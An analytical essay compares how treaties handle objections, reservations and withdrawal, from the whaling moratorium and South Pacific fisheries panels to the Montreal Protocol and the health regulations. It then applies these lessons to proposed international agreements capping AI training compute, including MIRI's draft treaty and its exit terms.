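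The trade rules had some effect where Japan had no reservation. Its reservation did not cover sei whales from the North Pacific, which its research fleet was taking on the high seas and landing for sale. In 2018 the CITES Standing Committee ruled that these landings broke the treaty. Japan then limited its sei whale hunt to its own waters, and the yearly catch fell from about 134 to 25. Japan was leaving the whaling convention at about the same time and gave up all whaling on the high seas, so the ruling may not fully explain the change.

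### The case that the opt-outs protected the ban

On a favourable view, the opt-outs let the Commission adopt a strict rule and keep it. Governments that could not accept a zero limit could lawfully refuse it, so they did not have to defeat the proposal or wreck the Commission, and the rule applied to everyone else.

The zero catch limit has stood for four decades. Three members are exempt today (Norway, Russia and Iceland), the same number as in late 1983, after Peru withdrew its objection. The number has not grown largely because Article V(3) set a deadline for objections, which stopped other members from objecting later, when they saw Norway hunting freely.

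Even with the opt-out clause, the ban was more than advice. Bowman argues that such a rule binds every government that stays silent. The fisheries lawyer William Burke took a different view, that rules from which members can opt out are more like recommendations. The cases of Brazil and South Korea support Bowman. Both missed the deadline for objecting in 1983, and neither has openly hunted whales for profit since the ban took effect.

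Laurence Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005), a study of why states withdraw from international agreements, argues that a government that can leave will accept a commitment it would otherwise refuse. The same freedom makes its promise less reliable to the other parties. The high catch limits that conservationist states conceded in 1982 suggest that they saw the trade-off in much the same way.

But the opt-outs themselves did not keep the number of whales killed under them low. Whaling under objection stopped between 1988 and 1992 largely because the United States threatened the objectors' fishing and seafood trade. After that threat faded, weak demand did much to limit the hunt. In some years Norwegian subsidies have equalled at least half the value of the whale meat landed. In 2024 Japan had more than 4,300 tonnes of unsold whale meat in freezers before the season began. Norway's quota for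 2026 is 1,641 whales, almost four times what its fleet caught the year before. If whale meat had been as profitable in 2005 as it was in the 1950s, the same three exemptions could have permitted a hunt large enough to make the ban pointless. An agreement that limits something in growing demand could not rely on weak demand to curb the use of its opt-outs.

### The case that the opt-outs hollowed it out

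Critics can answer that the ban restrains almost nobody who wants to hunt, because every country with a commercial whaling industry today is exempt from it. On this view, the opt-outs also ruined the politics of the Commission, because exempt states had little reason to accept a compromise and the other members could not change those states' behaviour by voting.

The failed talks of 2006 and 2010 are the best evidence for this, and Norway's position is the clearest case. Almost any deal would have replaced its freedom to set its own catch limit with an agreed one. The Commission even stopped protesting. Its members passed a series of resolutions against Norway's whaling between 1988 and 2001, but by 2024, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, they had made no formal statement of concern about commercial whaling for more than twenty years.

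Japan's behaviour is harder to fit into this explanation. After Japan withdrew its objection, it had no right to hunt commercially. It pressed harder for a compromise than the other two whaling states until its defeat in 2018, but won no concessions. Its research permits made waiting easier, but the main obstacle was that its opponents could keep the ban forever with just over a quarter of the votes. A zero limit with no end date removes the majority's reason to bargain, whether or not the minority can opt out.

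That points to the design of the ban, which has a review date but no test for raising the limit. The omission is common. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties Finke examined, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, specifies conditions under which the whole agreement ends. They mostly set rules for how a single dissatisfied state may leave.

In a 1995 article on the whaling commission and NAMMCO, the American international lawyer David Caron blamed outside pressure and warned of the risks of coercion in an organisation built on consent. The right to object normally moderates a majority, because the states that most need to be bound by a rule will opt out if it is too strict. When a powerful member punishes objectors, the majority can ignore that danger for a while, and the states under pressure start to look for another organisation.

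Caron's argument fits Iceland well, since Iceland left the Commission in 1992 and helped to found NAMMCO the same year. It also explains why the Commission had little reason to offer Japan anything once Japan had withdrawn its objection under American pressure. It fits Norway less well, since Norway faced repeated American threats and helped to found NAMMCO but never left, probably because it had kept its objection. The two states that left, Iceland and Japan, had no exemption they could use for commercial whaling. This is a small sample, but it suggests that the right to refuse a single rule can keep a government in a treaty it would otherwise abandon.

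Research on how easy treaties are to leave is less helpful. In 2010, Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau compared notice periods for withdrawal in 86 agreements. Finke reports that four months would rank at the 28th percentile, so the whaling convention's minimum of about six months is not among the shortest. But a ranking of notice periods cannot show whether longer notice keeps governments in a treaty. Japan's case gives little reason to think it does, because Japan spent thirty years trying to change the ban before it left, and a few more months would hardly have mattered.

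### What the record cannot settle

Nobody can know what would have happened without the opt-outs. Without an objection clause in 1946, one of the five governments whose ratification the convention needed might have refused to join. Without the clause in 1982, the Seychelles' proposal for a ban might have failed, or it might have passed and led Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union to leave together. Those three countries might also have stayed and obeyed the ban, which would have spared most of the 28,000 whales killed under objection.

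The countries that did leave the Commission provide only limited evidence of what the feared walkout would have done. Iceland did no commercial whaling while it was outside, and Japan's catch fell by about half after it left, so a walkout might have led to fewer whale deaths than its opponents assumed. But Iceland and Japan left one at a time, when the market for whale meat was already shrinking. If three large whaling fleets had left together in 1983, they would have faced no common limit in the Antarctic, and each would have had a reason to catch whales before the others did.

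It is just as uncertain whether a compromise would have been better for whales. The 2010 proposal would have put lower limits on all three whaling states and introduced international supervision. It would also have made commercial whaling respectable again, which might have attracted new investment and new countries. Governments that wanted an end to whaling preferred an imperfect ban to that risk. Their choice also had a drawback. Japan has a new factory ship and has returned to hunting fin whales, and it now makes such decisions without needing a vote in the Commission.

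## Stricter opt-out rules in later treaties

Under the whaling convention, Norway could refuse a catch limit of zero without giving a reason and then set its own quota. A later fisheries treaty for the South Pacific kept the right to object but made it much harder to use. Under the ozone and chemical weapons treaties, governments can refuse certain new rules only by withdrawing. Not every later agreement is stricter. The international health regulations, for example, still let any government refuse a change, much as the whaling convention does.

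### Objecting under the South Pacific fisheries convention

The South Pacific treaty, which covers fishing on the high seas, dates from 2009 and came into force in August 2012. It created the South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation (SPRFMO), whose Commission sets catch limits. The treaty text, which the Permanent Court of Arbitration publishes, sets out a basic procedure similar to the whaling convention's. The Commission first seeks consensus. If that fails, three-quarters of the members voting for or against can adopt a limit, which binds every member ninety days after notice.

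Under Article 17, a member may object within sixty days of the notice, but only if the decision unjustifiably discriminates against that member, "in form or in fact", or conflicts with the convention or the international law of the sea. A member cannot object merely because a limit is too low for its fleet. The objector must explain its grounds in detail and, at the same time, adopt its own measure that is "equivalent in effect" to the one it refuses and starts on the same date.

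The other members stay bound in the meantime. They get no second objection period like the one in Article V(3) of the whaling convention, but they have less need for one, because an objector that has to match the effect of the rule should gain little over its competitors.

A review panel then examines the objection. The objecting government appoints one member, the Commission's chairperson appoints another, and the two sides agree on a third, who may not be a national of the objecting state. If they cannot agree, the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration chooses the third member. The panel must be in place within thirty days of the end of the objection period and must report within another forty-five, so a case should take at most 135 days from the original notice. The objector normally pays 70 per cent of the costs.

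The objector's duties then depend on what the panel finds:

- If the decision discriminates and the substitute is equivalent, the substitute binds the objector in place of the decision.
- If the decision discriminates but the substitute falls short, the objector has sixty days to adopt the panel's version or start formal dispute proceedings.
- If the decision conflicts with the convention or the law of the sea, the Commission must meet within forty-five days to reconsider it.
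- If neither ground holds, the objector has forty-five days to obey or start dispute proceedings. It may keep its own measure for the time being if the panel finds it equivalent.

The weak point is the dispute proceedings. While they run, neither the decision nor the panel's version binds the objector, so a government could prolong its exemption by suing, though it would risk a binding judgment.

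Article 43 also forbids reservations, so a state cannot use one to exempt itself from a rule as Iceland did. Nor can members object to emergency measures, which the Commission may adopt when fishing seriously threatens a stock. These measures are temporary, and the Commission must reconsider them at its next meeting. A member that cannot accept these rules can leave on one year's notice without giving reasons.

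### Russia's missing quota in 2013

The Commission's first catch limit was for Chilean jack mackerel. Catches had peaked at about five million tonnes in 1995, and by 2010 the spawning stock was down to an estimated 3 per cent of its unfished level. In February 2013 the Commission limited the year's catch to 360,000 tonnes and divided it according to what each fleet had caught in 2010.

Russia had reported 41,315 tonnes for 2010, all from one ship, the *Lafayette*. But French inspectors had boarded the ship in Tahiti early that year and found no fishing gear, and Peruvian records showed that four Peruvian vessels had transferred 31,275 tonnes to it. The Commission disregarded the Russian figure, which left Russia with no quota. Russia objected on 19 April 2013 and set itself a limit of 19,944 tonnes, the share it would have had if the Commission had accepted its figure.

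The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2013) found that giving Russia no share of the catch was unjustifiable discrimination, though nobody had planned it. Russia had a long history in the fishery, and nobody had justified giving it nothing or the windfall this might bring the other members. The panel did not decide where the rest of the *Lafayette*'s fish had come from. It also found that Russia's own limit was not equivalent, because the extra fish would in practice have come out of other members' shares. The panel recommended that Russia fish only once the data showed that the total catch was likely to stay below 360,000 tonnes, and stop when the total reached that figure.

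Russia accepted this in August. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2023), from a later case, gives the reported catch for the year as 353,123 tonnes. Russia had won a right to what was left over, which was little. It gained more in 2014, when the Commission gave it a quota of 13,445 tonnes.

*Implementing Article 28 of the UN Fish Stocks Agreement*, a scholarly assessment of the case, is positive overall but points out that if a panel reads "equivalent in effect" strictly, the replacement may be just as unacceptable to the objecting state as the original rule. New Zealand had argued that no quota for Russia could be equivalent, since any quota would change either the total or someone else's share. The panel rejected that reading but recommended a measure close to what it would have required.

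### Ecuador's defeat in 2018

At their 2017 meeting, the members fixed their percentage shares of the jack mackerel catch until 2021. Ecuador missed the meeting because of the aftermath of an earthquake. It asked for a larger quota by letter, but too late for the working group to accommodate it. At the 2018 meeting it asked for 6,500 tonnes. The Commission voted to keep the agreed percentages, which gave Ecuador about 1,377 tonnes.

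Ecuador objected on both permitted grounds. As its substitute, it proposed to take more fish from what it called a reserve of 58,418 tonnes. This was the difference between the 576,000-tonne limit for the whole stock and the 517,582-tonne limit for the high seas and Chile's waters.

The review panel rejected all of Ecuador's arguments (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel*, 2018). It allowed the Commission wide discretion in dividing the catch and saw no compelling evidence that the Commission had exceeded it. Members had considered both of Ecuador's requests although both came late, and many of the other countries with quotas were also developing countries. The "reserve" was an allowance for fishing in Peru's and Ecuador's own waters, so using it on the high seas would have raised the binding limit. However, the panel added that keeping Ecuador's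 share so small for much longer might amount to discrimination.

The objection concerned only a small amount of fish that season, because Ecuador had already transferred its quota. Ecuador gained more by negotiating: in 2020 it agreed to apply the Commission's limits in its own waters, and its share rose from 0.24 to 1.26 per cent without reducing anyone else's. That was more than the 1.13 per cent it had asked for in 2018, although the new share covered its own waters as well as the high seas.

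### Russia and China in 2023

In February 2023 the members voted 13 to 3 to give Chile a larger share and admit three newcomers to the fishery, cutting every other share by about 7.9 per cent to make room. The new percentages were to last ten years. China, Peru and Russia voted against the change, and Russia and China then objected. China withdrew its objection on 2 June, sixteen days after the panel was complete, but still had to pay part of the costs up to that date.

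The panel found that Russia had not proved anything wrong with the shares themselves, since the same cut applied to everyone. But it concluded that the procedure had unjustifiably discriminated against Russia. Members had spent five days negotiating an arrangement meant to last a decade, and the panel knew of no preparatory talks. Three of the six members that had caught significant amounts since 2017 voted no. The ten members that had no quota, or transferred theirs and did little fishing, all voted yes.

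The practical difference was small. The Commission's measure gave Russia about 32,650 tonnes, Russia had claimed about 35,450, and the panel recommended a ceiling of 33,974. Russia remained bound by all the parts of the measure it had not objected to, including the overall limits.

World Fishing's *EU secures more Chilean jack mackerel* (2024) reports that a year later the members agreed on a new allocation for the next decade, this time by consensus. Under the convention, consensus means that no member, including Russia, formally objected when the Commission took the decision. SPRFMO lists the panel's report among the papers for that meeting, and the members replaced a ten-year allocation after only one year, which suggests that the panel's finding had some influence. Russia has kept fishing within the system. Its state fisheries institute, VNIRO (2026), reported that the country's quota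 for 2026 rose by 7.9 per cent along with the overall limit.

### How well the South Pacific rules have worked

SPRFMO's *Article 17*, the organisation's page on objections, lists only these three and omits the one China withdrew. The panels took 45, 41 and 45 days to report, all within the deadline. None of the cases led to an exemption like Norway's, which has lasted more than forty years. The 2023 panel's history of the fishery mentions no lawsuit after either of the earlier cases.

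But SPRFMO's opt-out rules were tested under easy conditions. Jack mackerel recovered so well that the binding limit rose from 360,000 tonnes in 2013 to 981,833 in 2023. SPRFMO's *COMM13 Report Annex 07a CMM 01 2025 Trachurus murphyi* (2025) notes that the basic harvest rule would have allowed 4,997,000 tonnes in 2025, over four times current catches, but a separate procedure capped the increase at 15 per cent. When a limit keeps rising, a commission can satisfy an unhappy member without taking tonnage from the rest. In all three disputes, the governments also accepted that there should be a limit and disagreed about how to divide the catch.

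Peru's waters are a larger gap in the system than objections. Peru has not agreed to apply the measures there, and the limit for the whole stock is only a recommendation in those waters. From 2019 to 2022, catches stayed below the limits every year in the area where they were binding, but the total catch exceeded the limit for the whole stock each year, by 59,028 tonnes in 2022. Some members blamed Peru. By comparison, the panel's extra allowance for Russia in 2023 was about 1,300 tonnes.

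Under these rules, Norway could not simply have refused the moratorium in 1982. It would have had to argue, for instance, that a blanket ban lacked the scientific basis the whaling convention requires, and a panel would have ruled on that by about 20 December. The Commission would have had to reconsider the ban if Norway won, and Norway would have had to stop whaling, go to court or leave the convention if it lost. Norway also could not easily have offered a substitute measure, because the only obvious equivalent to a catch limit of zero is the same limit.

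### Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Under Article 2(9), its parties can "adjust" the controls on a substance already on its lists, for example by bringing forward the date of a ban. They must try to reach consensus, but if they fail, two-thirds of the parties voting can decide, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after the official notice unless the parties choose another date. Adding a new substance requires a formal amendment, which binds only the governments that ratify it.

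The protocol forbids reservations, so a party that cannot accept an adjustment has to leave. It can do so only after four years under the controls, and it must give a year's notice. Leaving is also costly, because the protocol restricts trade in the controlled substances with non-parties.

The parties can, however, grant exemptions. The ban on the pesticide methyl bromide began in developed countries in 2005, but the parties allowed the United States to use more than a third of its 1991 baseline that year. The United States had to justify its needs again for later years, and the exempted amounts shrank. Unlike Norway's exemption from the whaling moratorium, these exemptions require the other parties' consent.

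The Montreal Protocol originally required developed countries only to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the century. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a full phase-out by 1996, and no party has left the protocol. But the parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus, so nobody knows whether a major power would obey one it had voted against. Compliance was also easier because industry had found substitutes for many uses and a fund helped developing countries with the cost. Russia missed the 1996 deadline and stopped producing CFCs only in 2000, with foreign funding. Because it had no right to opt out, it was in breach until then, and the other parties dealt with the breach through a compliance procedure.

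### Technical changes under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, bans an entire class of weapons. Article XXII prohibits reservations to the convention's articles and permits reservations to its annexes only if they are compatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

Ordinary amendments are very hard to pass because a single vote against one blocks it. Article XV provides a faster track for administrative and technical changes to the annexes, including any change to the lists of chemicals. The treaty's Executive Council examines the proposal and recommends whether to adopt it. If it recommends adoption and no party objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If any party objects, the full conference of the parties decides, by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus. An approved change normally takes effect for every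 party 180 days after notice.

An objection under this treaty can delay the change for everyone but, unlike one under the whaling convention, cannot exempt the objector. The objector can avoid the change entirely only by leaving the treaty, which requires ninety days' notice and reasons of "supreme interests".

The parties first used this track to add chemicals to the lists after the 2018 poisoning in Salisbury, England, with a nerve agent of the Novichok group. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed new entries, and Russia proposed its own. The conference adopted both sets by consensus in November 2019, and they took effect in June 2020, about twenty months after the first proposal. The new entries bound all parties, including Russia. This is good evidence that the track can work between hostile governments, but it is one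 case, and each side got something it had asked for.

National law can still limit how a treaty is applied, even if the treaty bans reservations. When the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, the Senate required that no samples collected by inspectors leave the country for analysis. A 1998 statute lets the President refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Neither measure is formally a reservation, but a President who used the statute could limit inspections much as a reservation would.

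### Rejecting amendments to the health regulations

The International Health Regulations set rules for how governments report and respond to disease outbreaks. Their opt-out comes from the constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO), which governments signed in 1946, the same year as the whaling convention. New regulations bind every member that does not reject them or enter a reservation in time.

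Under the International Health Regulations, a government can reject a whole amendment without giving reasons and stay under the old text indefinitely. Reservations face more scrutiny, and the regulations treat a partial rejection as a reservation. If a third of the other states object to a reservation, the World Health Assembly, where all WHO members vote, can refuse it by majority as incompatible with the regulations' purpose. A similar rule would have given the whaling commission a clear procedure for handling Iceland's reservation. But this rule also makes it easier for a government to reject a whole amendment than to reject part of one.

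The Assembly adopted a large set of amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024, with the American delegation taking part. Countries had ten months from the official notice of 19 September 2024 to reject them. On 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline, a new American administration did so, arguing that the amendments would give the WHO too much influence over domestic policy. The amendments took effect for most other countries that September.

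Under the whaling convention's initial ninety-day deadline, the time to object would have ended on 18 December 2024, a month before the change of government in Washington. A long deadline gives parliaments time to study a rule, but it also lets a new government undo what its predecessor agreed to. In 2022, the Assembly had already shortened the period from eighteen months to ten. Four governments rejected that change too, so the old deadline still applied to them.

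The United States left the WHO in January 2026 despite having the right to refuse. It had announced its withdrawal a year earlier, for wider reasons.

### The five designs compared

| Treaty | Who can escape a new rule | For how long and on what terms | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling convention | Any member that objects within about 90 to 210 days | Indefinitely, with no reasons and no substitute | Norway still hunts under its 1982 objection |
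| South Pacific fisheries convention | Any member that objects within 60 days on one of two grounds | Until a panel rules, or longer if the objector sues; it must adopt an equivalent measure | Three panel cases, all within the deadline and all about shares of a catch |
| Montreal Protocol (adjustments) | Nobody, unless the other parties grant an exemption | For the uses and amounts the parties allow | Much faster phase-outs, but no adjustment has needed a vote |
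| Chemical Weapons Convention (technical changes) | Nobody | An objection can only send the change to the full conference | New nerve agents listed in 2019 by consensus |
| International Health Regulations | Any state that rejects an amendment, now within 10 months | Indefinitely, with no grounds required; the old text still applies | The United States rejected the 2024 amendments and then left the WHO |

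## How draft AI agreements handle revision and exit

No government has accepted an international limit on AI training, so rules for changing such a limit or withdrawing from it exist only in researchers' proposals. Under the most detailed proposal, ordinary members cannot vote on the limit or refuse a change to it, and a government must give up its AI chips before it can leave.

### What companies and governments have signed so far

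On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that asks the companies for four layers of checks, including outside evaluators and board-level oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it creates no legally binding rules. A company that stops complying therefore breaks no law and needs no exit clause.

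Governments have mostly made similar promises to one another. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, list several, including the OECD's AI principles of 2019 and the G7's Hiroshima process of 2023, and point out that many rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. In the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024, governments committed to set up an independent scientific panel on AI, which can advise on limits but cannot impose them.

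The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. Scholefield and colleagues call it the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It obliges governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law in the use of AI, but does not limit the size of training runs.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence has generous opt-outs. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, and the convention does not cover national defence. The only reservation it permits is for federal states, whose central governments may lack power over some of the subjects it covers. A party can leave on about three months' notice without giving a reason. A training cap with the same security exclusion would do little to limit training, since a government could describe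 its largest training runs as a matter of national security.

### A cap that two governments control

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with a commentary on each article. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. They want governments to prevent anyone from building such AI until it can be done safely, which they think could take decades.

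The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and limits further training of an existing model to 10^23 FLOP. Runs above 10^22 FLOP need advance approval. The developer must submit its code and give supervised access to its data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing. Anyone may carry out smaller runs without approval.

Sixteen H100s, which are widely used Nvidia AI chips, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the cap of 10^24. At the same rate, 10,000 of them would reach about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a month, some 26 times the cap. Between 50 and 100 existing models had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues. Like the whaling moratorium, the cap would forbid something that powerful members were already doing.

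An Executive Council and a technical agency could each change the agreement. The council starts with only two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus. The agency's Director-General may change the thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, and either council member can veto it.

An emergency cut could therefore take effect within hours, whereas a new catch limit under the whaling convention takes at least ninety days. A lasting cut is much harder because it needs the consent of both governments. The draft does not specify whether the Director-General could reissue the same emergency change on the thirty-first day, but each council member has a general veto over the agency's decisions and would probably use it.

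The veto favours the government that wants more capable AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. After three years at that rate, a training run at an unchanged cap would achieve what now takes 27 times as much computation. The draft bans most research into better algorithms to prevent this. It assumes some progress will continue despite the ban, so it has the agency test new models and propose lower thresholds when necessary. If algorithms do keep improving, a government that prefers a looser limit can get one by vetoing a lower threshold.

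### What an ordinary member can do about a change

The council can also amend the treaty's articles. It must send all parties the proposed amendment and an explanation, but the amendment takes effect as soon as the council's members agree. Other governments may suggest amendments, which the council must consider but need not adopt. These governments may also attend a review conference every three years, but the conference has no stated power to change anything.

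A member such as Japan or India would therefore have no equivalent of Norway's right to object. It could complain about how others apply the agreement, but the council would decide the complaint. If the United States and China agreed to halve the cap, Japan would have to comply or leave. Under the general law of treaties, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, but the agreement's own amendment rules would override that default.

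Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement on the grounds that the United States and China lead in AI and would dominate any agreement whatever its text, and that a small council can respond quickly to new developments. They also think the consensus rule protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. These are good reasons to give the two leading powers a veto but weaker reasons to deny other countries a vote, since the draft depends on nearly every country joining, registering its chips and admitting inspectors.

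The agency can grant exceptions, which the draft calls carve-outs, for activities that the Director-General considers safe, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Exceptions may allow training runs above 10^24 FLOP under supervision. Either council member can veto an exception. Exemptions under the Montreal Protocol also need approval from other parties, whereas a government can issue a whaling research permit by itself. But under the draft only two governments hold a veto, and nothing prevents them from approving exceptions for each other's companies and vetoing everyone else's.

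MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the same text, spreads power more widely. Its council has fifteen members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten that the other parties help to elect for two-year terms. If the council cannot reach consensus on a new threshold within 24 hours, it decides by a simple majority of those voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could change the threshold for every party, including the United States and China.

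The articles themselves are much harder to change in this version. An amendment fails if a single party votes against it. Under a quicker procedure, an amendment that the council recommends passes unless a party rejects it within ninety days. The first deadline for objections in the whaling convention is also ninety days, but a party that rejects an amendment under this procedure blocks it for everyone instead of exempting only itself.

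In this version, any government can block a change to the articles but not a change to the cap. That would be hard for the United States or China to accept, since either could lose a vote on what its own companies may train. The version by Scher and colleagues solves this problem with a veto, but the veto also makes it easy to block a tighter cap.

### The "supreme interests" clause

Both versions have unlimited duration, and both borrow their exit clause from arms control. A party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The wording goes back to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and it has since become standard:

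| Treaty | Notice | Who has used the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 3 months | North Korea, in 1993 (suspended) and 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | 6 months | United States, which left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 3 months | Nobody |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | 6 months | United States, which left in 2019 |
| START, 1991 | 6 months | Nobody |
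| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 90 days | Nobody |
| New START, 2010 | 3 months | Nobody, though Russia suspended its participation in 2023 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | 12 months | Nobody |

(Finke gives the notice period in the Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months, but Article X requires three.)

The words "if it decides" let the departing state judge for itself whether an event is extraordinary and whether its supreme interests are at stake. Other parties can criticise its reasons, but the clause does not let them reject the withdrawal. In practice, the state has to wait before leaving and, under most of these treaties, explain its decision.

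North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids it to acquire nuclear weapons. It suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it again announced its withdrawal, citing American hostility and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It claimed that only one day of its notice period remained. Many other parties do not recognise this withdrawal, and the United States considers North Korea to be in breach of the treaty. The legal dispute did not slow the weapons programme. North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006, and the Security Council responded with sanctions, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge were not enough to stop the programme.

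The United States had an easier exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union that restricted defences against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001. He argued that the treaty prevented the country from developing protection against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks", and did not base the withdrawal on a Russian violation. President Putin called the decision a mistake but accepted that the treaty allowed it. The United States left six months later and faced no sanctions.

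The same clause restrained a weak state slightly and a strong one hardly at all. That is a poor sign for a limit on AI training, which would matter most to the strongest states. Extraordinary events would also occur far more often in AI than they did in missile defence. A new training method or the discovery of a secret data centre could qualify. Finke expects the most likely trigger to be a country outside the agreement that is about to catch up. Finke also thinks the same event might justify leaving under the general rule on fundamental changes of circumstances, even if the treaty had no exit clause.

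Both MIRI drafts require a departing state only to give notice, whereas the Non-Proliferation and Anti-Ballistic Missile treaties, on which they are modeled, also require it to describe the events that led it to leave. Neither draft copies a stricter rule in the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, under which a party that is involved in an armed conflict when its notice period ends stays bound until the conflict is over. A government might most want to train a more powerful model during a war or under the threat of one.

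### What a departing government must give up

Scher and colleagues add conditions to the exit clause that they say go beyond what they found in earlier treaties. A government must give twelve months' notice. During that year, it must help the agency and the council certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI systems after it leaves. To do this, it must ship its AI chips and advanced chip-making equipment to a place the council approves, or permanently disable them.

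The rule applies to any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. It therefore covers nearly every data centre with AI chips, including many that only run existing models for hospitals or banks. A country would have to dismantle most of its AI industry before leaving this agreement, whereas Japan kept its whaling fleet when it left the whaling convention.

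Leaving the agreement would not free a state from the cap either. The draft authorises "protective actions" against any state, inside or outside the agreement, when there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. These may include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Another article creates a presumption that unauthorised training above the limits has that aim. A former member that trained a model at twice the cap could therefore face an attack, whatever it said the model was for.

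The draft allows force only when it is necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, a government must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The attacker must publish its purpose and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not annex territory. But any party can act without asking the agreement's own council, which reviews the action only afterwards. Since that council works by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

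This part of the draft is legally weak. A treaty cannot impose duties on a country outside it without that country's consent. The members can promise not to retaliate against one another's strikes, but that promise no longer binds a country that has left. The draft justifies pre-emptive strikes under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training an AI model is not an armed attack, and many governments dispute that a state may strike first even against a weapon.

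The threat might deter a small country, but it would be much less credible against the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons. A government that believed its supreme interests required more powerful AI would have little reason to spend a year disabling the chips needed to build it. It would be more likely to break the agreement openly, or to stay in and cheat. The exit terms could then produce the violations Finke expects from agreements with too little flexibility.

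Scher and colleagues reply that few countries would want to leave. They assume a world in which leaders already fear superintelligence, and membership has a large benefit because only members may own AI chips in quantity. A country that left would also lose the existing models it could otherwise go on using. This argument holds if most governments believe the risk is that serious, but an exit clause matters most when a government has stopped believing this, perhaps after an election.

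The authors have doubts about their own terms. They think the agreement needs barriers to withdrawal, because one departure could set off others, but they admit that this is difficult in practice and give North Korea as the example. They mention stronger options that they left out:

- switches inside the chips that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters;
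- chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences;
- data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if their owner withdrew.

Each would make leaving physically difficult, not just illegal. The first two depend on secure hardware that the authors thought was probably two to five years away. They also considered closing down existing chips and chip factories, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided this would cost too much, but with the chips still in place, a government that broke the agreement could move quickly. In its notes to the other version, MIRI says its authors are not policymakers and are "not well-versed in international law".

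### A five-year term and four months' notice

Finke assumes, less optimistically, that China and the members of NATO have signed an agreement to cap training, that some less capable countries have not, and that nobody can switch off anyone else's chips. Governments would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. The question is when the parties should relax or end the cap.

The paper surveys eight precedents: the Paris Agreement, the ozone treaties, the Washington Naval Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, START, and the treaties on missile defence, non-proliferation and the prohibition of nuclear weapons. It does not include the whaling convention. Finke therefore considers how a whole agreement might loosen or end, and how a state might leave it, but not how a state might refuse one new rule and remain a member.

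Finke uses the term "reservation provisions" incorrectly, to cover any possibility of modifying a treaty after it comes into force, including an agreed condition for raising the cap. A reservation, such as Iceland's on paragraph 10(e), exempts only the state that makes it. A clause that raises the cap for everyone once the parties have solved certain safety problems is an ordinary term of the treaty, so other governments could not object to it as they did to Iceland's reservation.

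Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. The most important is accuracy, or whether the condition reflects the real level of danger. The others are respect for national sovereignty, ease of verification and precedent. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it is inaccurate because AI will not necessarily be safe when the limit expires. Progress in safety research is the most accurate condition, but experts do not agree on how much progress would be enough.

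The recommendation combines the two. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing it. These conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the parties would then have to accept them. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

The whaling moratorium stayed in force when its review ended in deadlock, whereas Finke's agreement would end after five years unless the parties agreed to continue it. A government that wanted to train larger models would therefore only have to wait. Finke recognises part of this problem, noting that developers who expected the cap to lapse could spend the last years preparing for it, and that companies would know exactly when to lobby. Finke also suggests letting a chosen group of signatories decide if unanimity looks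 unlikely, which would again raise the question of who gets a vote.

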